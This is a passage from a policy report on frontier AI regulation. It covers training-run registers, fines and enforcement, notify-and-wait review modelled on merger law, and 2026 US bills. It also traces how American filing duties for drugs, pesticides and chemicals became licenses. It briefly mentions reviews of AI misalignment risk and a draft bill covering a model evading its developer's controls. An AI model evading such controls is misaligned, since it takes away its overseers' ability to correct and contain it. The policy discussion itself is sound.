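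The terms were even stricter for a smaller METR review published in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions. Readers can therefore see all of the reasoning, though the reviewers had little information to work from. The November reviewers saw a great deal more but could publish little of it.

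A British House of Commons committee then asked for the full November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointing out that a reason for keeping material from the public does not justify withholding it from Parliament. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

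A filing statute should adopt Byrne's distinction. Anthropic's concern about rivals is a fair reason to redact a public document, but the regulator should receive the auditor's full report and decide what to publish. The statute should also give the auditor a right to the records it asks for. Anthropic volunteered for this examination, and a company with more to hide would probably have declined.

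### Sanctions

New York's fine of $1,000 a day for having no current disclosure statement adds up to $365,000 over a year. That is at most 0.07% of a covered developer's revenue, based on revenue of $500 million, and 0.0007% for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

A small fine may still be enough when filing is cheap and discloses little, as in New York, but it is too small for a register of training runs. If hiding a run from competitors for six months were worth $20 million to Larkfield, a daily fine of $1,000 would cost it only about $180,000, even if officials caught it on the first day. In New York, a developer may also face a court order and the attorney general's much larger penalties for missing reports and false statements about catastrophic risk.

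| Sanction | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a day for a year | $365,000 | $365,000 | Trivial for a large company |
| 3% of yearly turnover | $15 million | $1.5 billion | Slow to impose, and small for a developer with little revenue |
| Removal from the register | Depends on what an unregistered developer may not do | The same | No effect on a developer that never registered |
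| Ban on using unregistered models | Most commercial sales | Most commercial sales | Little effect on a model used only internally |

A fine based on turnover scales with company size. To match 3% for the smaller company in the table, New York would have to charge about $41,000 a day. *AI Model Registries* favors such fines and cites examples from elsewhere. Meta's Irish subsidiary paid €1.2 billion over data transfers, around 2% of turnover, and Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty for software that cheated emissions tests was about 1.9% of its yearly sales. The Volkswagen case is a useful precedent for inaccurate filings because the company reported test results that did not reflect how its cars behaved on the road. However, turnover is a poor measure of what a developer funded by investors can pay. The EU's law accounts for this by setting the maximum fine at €15 million when 3% of turnover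 would be less.

*AI Model Registries* proposes a ban on using unregistered models as the main sanction, backed by fines. The government would not pursue ordinary users, but after a grace period of six to twelve months to learn the rule, it would fine businesses that built an unregistered model into their products. Phone makers and search engine companies would then require their suppliers to guarantee by contract that their models were registered, and so do much of the enforcement themselves. Pharmacies in the United States must similarly check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner, and employers must check that a worker may lawfully work. The approach is especially attractive for a small office because it needs few inspectors.

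It also punishes customers for a developer's filing failures. If Larkfield missed a deadline by a week, thousands of businesses might have to switch models. Removal from the register has the same drawback wherever such a ban exists, so both sanctions should be reserved for refusal to file or deliberate deception, with notice and a hearing first. Neither has much effect on a model with no customers. Egan and Heim's scheme suits that case better, because the government could direct a cloud provider to stop supplying computing to a company that broke the rules. That remedy wouldn't work against a developer with its own data center, for which a large fine or a court order is probably the only practical sanction.

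### A register without enforcement

A large penalty does little if officials never impose it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, generally within a year of completing the trial. Sponsors that don't can be fined more than $10,000 a day. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre downloaded the register's data between March 2018 and September 2019, identified every trial whose results were due, and checked whether and when each sponsor had submitted them.

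Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of 4,209 trials (40.9%). By the end of the study, they had reported results for 2,686 (63.8%), leaving more than 1,500 unreported. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and sponsors that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. Regulators had not fined anyone. The Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

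American banks behaved similarly. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. The fine was small for a large bank, so other banks presumably reported more because they realized regulators had started checking.

A frontier AI register should get better compliance than ClinicalTrials.gov, since it would have perhaps a dozen filers, most of them with legal departments. The results for inexperienced sponsors suggest that missed deadlines will come from newcomers, who may need reminders more than fines. The trials register's practice of having sponsors register a trial when it starts is worth copying, because it lets anyone see later that results are overdue. If AI developers gave notice before a training run, the office could automatically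 flag a missing final entry. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing trial results only because the register was public. If AI filings are confidential, the office should publish how many are late and, after a warning, which companies owe them.

### Legal challenges

A developer facing a fine in the United States might argue that the duty violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that a state may require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. A list of owners or a count of operations looks factual, but a court might not apply a rule about advertising to a confidential filing.

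Requirements to report opinions are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than requirements to report facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that a compulsory public statement about catastrophic risk also forces it to take a position on a disputed subject. The state could reply that it asks only what the company does about the risk and lets the company choose its own words. That reply is stronger for a confidential report, which informs a regulator without making the company say anything to the public. Drafters can lower the legal risk by asking for facts, such as which tests the company ran, and keeping questions of judgment in confidential reports.

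Trade secrets raise a different constitutional question, because the government must pay for property it takes. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had submitted research data to register its pesticides, and objected when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to disclose some of it and use it in judging rivals' applications. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property. It found no taking of data that Monsanto had filed knowing the law allowed such use, but held that there could be one for data filed when the law promised confidentiality. A statute should therefore specify from the start who may see each field of a filing, and officials should not loosen those rules for information they already hold.

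xAI raised both objections when it sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That was not a final ruling, but if a duty to publish can survive this first test, a duty to file the same facts confidentially should have a better chance.

State registers face a further threat from the federal government. In the December 2025 order that created the task force to challenge state AI laws, Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. The order cannot override a state statute by itself, but Congress can, and so can an agency acting within powers Congress has given it. The commission was set up to regulate communications and probably has no such power over AI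 models. The task force can also argue that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates models developed elsewhere. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. New York has a similar defense because its duty applies to developers that develop, deploy or operate models in the state. It would have little defense against an act of Congress that expressly overrode state filing duties, and officials would lose the filings unless the act created a federal register to replace the state ones.

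## Adding a waiting period in which the government may object

With registration alone, a developer that files truthfully and on time owes no fine, even if officials find its filing alarming. Notify-and-wait gives officials a limited period in which they can stop the model. The period starts once the filing is complete and pauses whenever officials send questions, until the developer answers. Officials can clear the model early, or they can object and give reasons, and the developer may appeal the objection. If they do neither, the developer may go ahead when the period ends.

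### How merger review works

The United States has reviewed large mergers in this way since Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976. Before then, the government often had to sue after the companies had combined. Its case against El Paso Natural Gas, which had bought another pipeline company, lasted 17 years.

If a deal is large enough (the basic threshold was $126.4 million in 2025), both companies must file with the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. The buyer also pays a fee, which in 2025 ranged from $30,000 to more than $2 million. For most deals, a 30-day waiting period starts when both filings are complete, and staff can send back an incomplete filing. Companies that combine before the period ends can be fined more than $50,000 a day. In January 2025, three oil producers agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for doing so.

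One of the two agencies then takes the case. It can end the wait early, let the 30 days run out, or send a "second request", which is a long demand for documents and data. A second request extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, which usually takes months. To block the merger, the agency has to ask a federal court for an injunction and argue that the merger may substantially lessen competition. If it doesn't go to court, the companies can merge once the wait ends.

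Companies reported 1,805 deals in the 2023 fiscal year, and the agencies sent second requests on 37, or about 2%. They challenged 28 deals, and most of those challenges ended without a trial because the companies dropped or restructured the deal.

The government can still sue after the waiting period ends. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost in November 2025. The companies had no guarantee against a later challenge, but the government found it very hard to win so late.

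### When the clock should run

Before training, officials can examine the developer's security and plans but have no model to test, so a waiting period at this stage makes sense only if the law limits objections to those subjects. Before release, they can read test results and try the model themselves, but by then the developer may have used it internally for months. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate in September 2026 for more examination of models before internal and external deployment.

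A waiting period before internal use is the hardest to define, because engineers try out partly trained models throughout a training run. The statute could require the wait before the developer first lets the model change the company's own code or access the internet, which would still permit testing in isolation.

The cost of waiting depends heavily on the stage of development. Larkfield, the hypothetical start-up, pays $2.1 million a day to rent its chips. It books them on January 29, 2027, plans to start training on March 1 and hopes to release the model on September 20. Suppose its safety tests finish on August 31, and the new model would add $500,000 to profit each day it is on sale.

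| Window | Larkfield files | It may begin | Delay | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before training | January 29 | March 1, as planned | None | None |
| 90 days before training | January 29 | April 29 | 59 days | Up to $124 million in idle chips |
| 30 days before release | August 31 | September 30 | 10 days | $5 million |
| 90 days before release | August 31 | November 29 | 70 days | $35 million |

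Larkfield could avoid the 59-day delay by filing on December 1, before it had booked any chips, but then officials would review a plan that might change. Given these drawbacks, a 90-day wait before training is hard to justify, since a simple notice gives officials most of the same information without a wait.

The 70-day delay before release would also reduce Larkfield's lead. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the compute used to train leading models rises by about 36% in 70 days, so by the time Larkfield's model went on sale, a rival's newer model might have overtaken it.

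Merger law avoids most of this cost by using a short window and extending it only for the cases that worry officials. Suppose the AI agency sends Larkfield questions on September 25, Larkfield answers on October 15, and officials then have 30 more days. The model goes on sale 55 days late, on November 14, at a cost of $27.5 million. If officials questioned one in ten such models, the average cost per model would be $7.25 million, about a fifth of the cost of a flat 90-day wait.

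The exception is a developer that wants to publish its model's parameters. A 90-day window from the start seems reasonable in that case, because the government could not recover the copies by issuing an order later. The developer could still sell access to the model on its own servers after the shorter wait.

### What officials must prove

The government needs a legal standard for objecting. The 2026 proposals commonly refer to "imminent" danger, which suits an emergency order against a model already in use but is a poor standard for a waiting period. A model that only its developer can access may threaten nobody until its release, even if releasing it would be reckless. A better standard would let the government object when release would create a material risk of a listed harm, such as a biological attack, that the developer's safeguards do not adequately reduce.

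Each of those words needs a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law that requires companies to report critical cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents count.

The burden of proof could follow merger law too. When the government shows that a merger would give one company a very large share of a market, courts presume that the merger is harmful. The companies must then produce evidence that it isn't, but the government still has to persuade the judge. For AI, the agency could publish a danger threshold, such as the ability to substantially help a novice trying to make a biological weapon. A developer whose model reached the threshold would have to produce evidence that its safeguards work. For models below the threshold, the agency would have to make the whole case.

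This arrangement keeps the procedure from becoming a licensing system, since most developers would never have to prove that their models are safe. It may also help the procedure survive a legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to bear the burden of proof and to seek a judge's decision promptly. A court that treated publishing a model's parameters as speech might well require the same of an AI agency.

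The appeal also needs a deadline. A developer that wins after a year has lost most of its model's value, so an objection that stays in force throughout an open-ended appeal would work much like a refusal.

### Proposals before 2026

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme risks from AI. It covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training and get a license before release, with stricter terms for riskier models. The framework combined notification with licensing but did not include the intermediate option of a waiting period. A later Senate bill that King cosponsored would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce.

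A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Without a deadline for the tests, a slow laboratory could delay a model's release as much as a licensing office could.

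The plan that the Institute for Security and Technology commented on in June 2026 would create a waiting period but give the government no power to object. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would evaluate each frontier model before release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish by the deadline. CAISI could not block a model even if it finished early and found a serious danger.

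### Who must act under the 2026 bills

Most of the federal proposals of 2026 would let the government block a model but would not require the developer to wait before releasing it. A discussion draft in June relied on private audits after training and, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes, gave no federal agency a veto. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Three bills with such a power were under consideration by early December.

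| Proposal | Who must act to stop a model? | May the developer release it if the government says nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, by persuading a court | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, original and revised | The government, by blocking the model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Secretary of Commerce, by blocking the model | Apparently, but only after government testing |
| MONITOR Act | Nobody, since the developer needs approval | No |

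Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first of them, the original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power attached. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

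The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. The order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings. Anyone who broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day.

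The Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" at the hearing, but could choose the hearing officer. The developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, and a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under merger law, by contrast, the government must win an injunction to delay a deal beyond the waiting period. The faster procedure is defensible when the danger could arise within days, but 45 days is a long time to go without a judge in an ordinary disagreement about whether a model is ready for release.

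The bill would also protect developers by barring any official, including the president, from using another law to stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision is aimed at improvised controls such as the export restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026, although an official could try to get around it by giving a different reason.

Commerce could act at any time, since the power doesn't depend on a filing, but it would first have to learn of the danger. Larkfield would have to hire an auditor to check that it followed its own safety framework, but it wouldn't need the fuller assessment by a government-licensed evaluator, which applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Commerce might therefore know little about Larkfield's model until customers were using it. Requiring a filing 30 days before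 release would fix this and turn the bill into a notify-and-wait regime.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal partner. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. It keeps a power to block dangerous models but, unlike the original, would not override stronger state laws.

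The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced in 2026, goes further. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months.

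The SAFE AI Act creates a license if a developer must wait when the evaluators are late, so the final text should specify in one sentence whether the developer may go ahead.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would clearly require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill relies on independent organizations for evaluations. Schiff (2026) had praised a similar idea in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calling for truly independent monitors inside the companies.

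### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. AI companies could pay the evaluators, who would be registered with the Commerce Department and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any such risk.

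The thresholds are close to those in the original FRONTIER Act. The main difference is procedural. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not issuing an order. He also thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

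Other critics focused on the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and AI research done by AI.

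Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Requiring the government to go to court is not unreasonable in itself, since merger law does the same. But merging companies have to wait while the government prepares its case. The reported terms of Anthropic's draft include no comparable wait, so a developer could release a model while Commerce was still drafting its petition. A 30-day waiting period, and a short automatic hold once Commerce had filed, would make the court requirement much easier to defend.

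### Too few staff and too little time

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that under the June plan, CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The merger agencies have also struggled to keep up. During a surge of filings in August 2021, the Federal Trade Commission began warning some companies that its investigation would continue after the waiting period ended and that they would merge at their own risk.

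Suppose four AI companies file in the same week, and the agency has two test teams that each need three weeks per model. In 30 days the teams can finish two models and start on the other two. The statute could let the agency head extend the window once, by up to 30 days, if the agency lacks staff and publishes its reasons. Filing fees could pay for more testers, as merger fees help pay for merger review. Congress would also have to set up a proper office to implement the law. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, criticizes the original bill on this point.

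One objection to letting the government extend the window is that every review will become a long one. The 2% rate of second requests for mergers does little to answer this, because most mergers are plainly harmless, unlike most frontier models. A closer comparison may be the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security. In 2023 more than half of the full notices it received went on to a second-stage investigation. If every model drew questions, Larkfield's expected cost would rise from $7.25 million to $27.5 million, not far below the cost of a flat 90-day wait.

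Merging companies also agree to delays that the law doesn't require. In the hope of avoiding a lawsuit, they often promise not to close the deal for weeks after they have answered a second request. The law firm Dechert has found that significant merger investigations average around 11 months. A drafter could allow only one round of questions and cap the agency's own time at 60 days, plus the single staffing extension. The agency would then have to object or let the developer proceed. It should publish how many waiting periods it extends, so that legislators can see whether extensions have become routine.

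Customers may also take the end of the waiting period as official approval. Early clearance is more likely to be misread this way because officials must act to grant it. The notice could state only that the waiting period has ended, and any ban on advertising registration as approval could also cover the notice. The statute should also prevent developers from using the notice as a defense in lawsuits over harm the model caused.

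The remaining objection, that 30 days is too short to evaluate a frontier model, is probably right for a full evaluation that starts from scratch. METR had access to Anthropic for 78 days for its October assessment, which concerned the pace of research, not the safety of one model. But officials would only need to decide within 30 days whether to ask questions about the model. In Larkfield's case, they would have known about the training run since January, and they would have the company's test results and access to the model from the first day of the window. Some dangers will still appear only after release, when users find abilities that the testers missed, so the agency also needs the power to suspend a model after the window closes.

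## How filing duties in other industries became permission systems

Congress has turned at least five American filing duties into licenses, although merger review has kept its notify-and-wait form for 50 years. A company used to be able to go ahead if officials missed a deadline or had no power to turn it away, but now it has to wait for their approval, however long that takes.

| Industry | Original duty | What happened if officials did nothing | License since | Years between the two laws |
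|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | A license that officials could not refuse, 1912 | No broadcasting, but a court could order them to issue the license | 1927 | 15 |
| Medicines | Application with safety evidence, 1938 | Sale became lawful on the 60th day | 1962 | 24 |
| Pesticides | Registration, 1947 | No sale, but officials had to register the product if its maker insisted | 1964 | 17 |
| Lower-risk medical devices | Notice, 1976 | Sale could begin after 90 days | 1990 | 14 |
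| New chemicals | Notice, 1976 | Manufacture could begin after 90 days | 2016 | 40 |

### Officials who could not refuse

The Radio Act of 1912 made it a misdemeanor to transmit without a license from the Secretary of Commerce. This licensing was closer to registration. The Federal Judicial Center explains that Congress had radio telegraphy in mind and gave the secretary too little power to reject unworthy applicants. Herbert Hoover, who became secretary in 1921, nevertheless refused to renew the license of Intercity Radio, a New York telegraph company, because its signals interfered with other stations.

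In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had to issue a radio license to anyone who met the requirements of the Radio Act of 1912, though he could still choose the wavelength. According to Bethel University's summary of the case, *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, the judges relied partly on a statement by the chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, who had described issuing the licenses as "compulsory".

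Three years later the secretary lost most of that power too. His department had limited Zenith's Chicago station to two hours a week, so Zenith moved to another frequency without permission and the government prosecuted it. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), a district judge held that the secretary could not add restrictions that the act did not contain. The attorney general agreed in July. By the following February almost 200 new stations had gone on the air, many stations had changed frequency or power as they liked, and listeners often heard several at once. Congress then passed the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission with power to refuse a license unless the station would serve the public interest.

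Radio is a weak precedent for AI because two stations on the same frequency ruin each other's signals, so some applicants must be refused, whereas one company's model doesn't stop another's from running. But the two rulings are a useful warning to anyone drafting a register. Hoover had acted for years as if he could refuse or restrict a license, and the courts found that he couldn't. A statute should state plainly whether officials may refuse a filing, or a judge may have to decide the question at a bad time.

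The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (1947) required a manufacturer to register each pesticide with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. The manufacturer filed the label, its claims for the product and, if officials asked, its test results. If officials thought the product broke the act's rules, they had to tell the manufacturer what to correct. A manufacturer that disagreed could demand registration in writing, and the department then had to register the product "under protest" and send the manufacturer a written warning.

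The act did not require anyone to warn buyers about officials' objections to a product, and it treated a product as misbranded if its label mentioned registration at all. The labeling rule presumably stopped companies from presenting registration as official approval, but it left farmers with no way to tell an ordinary product from one that officials had tried to reject. A law that forbids companies to advertise their registration should therefore let officials publish their objections.

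The department could still act against a dangerous product once it was on sale, since registration was no defense against the act's other rules. But it considered some of the products it had registered under protest unsafe, and this became a public embarrassment in 1963. In the U.S. Senate's *Interagency Coordination in Environmental Hazards* (1963), the transcript of a hearing that June, Senator Abraham Ribicoff acknowledged that protest registration was infrequent but called it a shocking loophole. The department had refused to tell reporters which products were involved. Ribicoff demanded the list by the end of the day and threatened to disclose it on the Senate floor.

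President Kennedy's science advisers had recommended ending protest registration, the Secretary of Agriculture already supported the change, and Congress made it within a year. *Public Law 88-305* (1964) let the department refuse a registration, or suspend one immediately to prevent an imminent hazard. It also terminated every existing protest registration on the day it took effect. In return, a company that was refused could ask for a review by experts chosen through the National Academy of Sciences, then request a public hearing, and finally go to court.

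The 1964 law let officials refuse registration, but they still judged products mainly by their labels and direct dangers. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (Fisher, Winik and colleagues, 1994) describes a much larger change in 1972, when Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had taken over the work two years earlier, not to register pesticides that caused unreasonable harm to the environment. Congress also required the agency to review every pesticide already on the market within four years. By 1988 the agency had made so little progress that Congress set a new nine-year timetable. The law still calls the decision "registration", so the word came to describe a license.

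### When silence stopped meaning yes

Medicines started with a stricter rule. After Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, the U.S. Congress passed a 1938 act requiring manufacturers to file an application with evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless officials acted. They could postpone that date to as late as 180 days after filing, or refuse the application after offering the company a hearing. They could refuse if the tests showed that the drug was unsafe or if they had too little information to tell. The company therefore carried much of the burden of proof, even though it could sell the drug if officials did nothing.

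Frances Kelsey, a doctor who became a drug reviewer in August 1960, described the deadline in an oral history that the FDA published. Reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day because a drug could go on sale if somebody forgot about it. Kelsey had heard that this had happened once. The agency had only about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, and some worked half-time.

That September, Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. She was the newest reviewer, and they expected the review to be easy. The American company, Merrell, had sent about thirty doctors' reports, many of which she thought were more like testimonials than scientific studies. The chemist and the pharmacologist reviewing the application also found problems. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey wrote to Merrell on November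 10, just as her time ran out, to say the application was incomplete. This gave her another 60 days.

Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found more gaps, and the review period started again. Early in 1961 Kelsey happened to read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked thalidomide to painful nerve damage. By the end of the year doctors abroad had connected it to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The drug injured thousands of babies in other countries and a much smaller number in the United States, where Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors under a research exemption.

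Under the 1938 law, thalidomide stayed off the American market only because a reviewer kept objecting. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer a hearing, unless the company agreed to an extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the company still could not sell the drug. Companies also had to show that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Officials could require animal tests before trials on people.

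The new demands for evidence probably mattered more than the change in what the agency's silence meant. Reviewers could already hold a drug back by repeatedly calling its application incomplete, so the old waiting period was close to a license whenever they were paying attention. Kelsey recalled that the thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about the size of a big-city telephone directory. Later applications filled 150 to 200 volumes.

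This history complicates the case for limiting officials to one round of questions during an AI waiting period. Under such a limit, the FDA would have had to decide much sooner whether to refuse thalidomide or let it go on sale. It could have refused, because the law let it reject an application for lack of evidence. An AI law that limits questions should likewise let officials object when evidence is missing, at least for models that have reached a published danger threshold.

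In 1976, Congress applied a waiting period to medical devices as well. As the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains, only the highest of three risk classes needed approval. For the other two, the manufacturer had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before it began selling the device and, on paper, could go ahead if it heard nothing.

Before 1990, a medical device manufacturer did not need a letter from the FDA to sell a new device, but it had a good reason to wait for one. The law automatically put a new device in the highest class unless it was "substantially equivalent" to one already in a lower class. If a company sold its device without a letter and the FDA later disagreed that it was equivalent, the company had been selling an unapproved device. Since the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, a manufacturer has needed an FDA order finding the device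 equivalent before selling it.

Congress expected the FDA to write performance standards that manufacturers of middle-class devices would have to meet. MD+DI's *FDA Regulatory Programs*, a trade magazine article, reports that officials placed about 1,100 types of device in that class but issued only one standard in some 20 years, for monitors that detect when a baby stops breathing. The notice instead became the main route by which officials cleared devices for sale, a role Congress had not planned for it. The same could happen to an AI notification law if legislators rely on safety standards that nobody has yet managed to write.

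The waiting period lasted longest in the chemical industry. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify EPA 90 days before it manufactured a new chemical, and the agency could extend the period to 180 days. If EPA took no action in that time, the company could begin manufacturing. It did not have to run a standard set of safety tests first, so officials often had to estimate a chemical's dangers from its structure and its resemblance to other chemicals.

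A 2016 amendment required EPA to make a formal finding on the risk of each new chemical before anyone could manufacture it. EPA says it had previously made such findings for only about a fifth of new chemicals, so the same number of notices now required about five times as many findings. Officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the requirement had significantly increased their work.

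Long delays followed. GAO reported in 2023 that EPA typically made its finding within 90 days less than 10% of the time. The figures cover 1,163 reviews EPA completed between 2017 and 2022, according to the National Law Review. The share that took 181 days or more ranged from 53% to 90%. Under the old law, a company whose chemical raised no concern could usually have started within three months. Now, if EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

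The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, gives even worse figures for pending cases. Of 453 chemicals under review, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. These figures overstate the typical wait because they leave out cases that officials finished quickly, but the difference between the two laws is still large. EPA's delays are also easier to count than the harmful chemicals that went into use before 2016 because the 90 days had run out.

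### Securities, where companies choose to wait

In the cases above, Congress changed the law. For sales of securities to the public, the law still lets a company proceed if the regulator does not respond, but companies have mostly given up that right.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC checks whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know, but does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The statement takes effect 20 days after filing unless the SEC intervenes. However, companies routinely include a delaying amendment, which postpones the effective date until the SEC's staff have finished their review and declared the statement effective.

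Companies answer the SEC staff's questions before an initial public offering (IPO) partly because they usually settle the price just before the sale. Amending the registration statement to add the price restarts the 20-day waiting period unless the SEC agrees to an earlier date, so the company has a strong reason to satisfy the staff first. The company can also owe investors damages if the statement is misleading, and the staff's comments may help it find mistakes.

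When the federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, the SEC stopped reviewing registration statements and declaring them effective. A company's statement could still take effect without the staff if the company left out the delaying amendment and waited 20 days, but this was awkward for an IPO because the company would have had to fix the price long before the sale. On October 9 the staff solved most of the problem by issuing guidance that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that left pricing details out of the statement and set the price after it took effect (Skadden 2025).

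By the sixth week of the shutdown, companies were dropping the delaying amendment for both first-time and later share sales, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Taking the Plunge* (2025), and the stock exchanges had indicated that they would accept this with some conditions. The SEC reopened on November 13. DLA Piper's *SEC publishes filing guidance following end of government shutdown* (2025) reports that companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown, though that total isn't limited to companies that had dropped the amendment. Those that had dropped it did not have to restore it, as Winston & Strawn's *Back in Business* notes, and they remained liable for false statements.

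The 20-day rule thus proved useful after decades in which few companies had relied on it. Under a true licensing system, nobody could have started a new offering that needed the SEC's approval until the agency reopened. Yet even the companies that used the rule for an IPO benefited from a promise by the staff, and after the shutdown of 2018–2019, many companies that had removed the delaying amendment returned to the older habit of including it.

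An AI developer could end up in the same position if its investors or largest customers refused to deal with it until officials had cleared its model. A statute can do little about what customers demand, but it can make the automatic route more practical, for instance by letting a developer correct a minor detail in its filing without restarting the waiting period.

### European duties that became lighter

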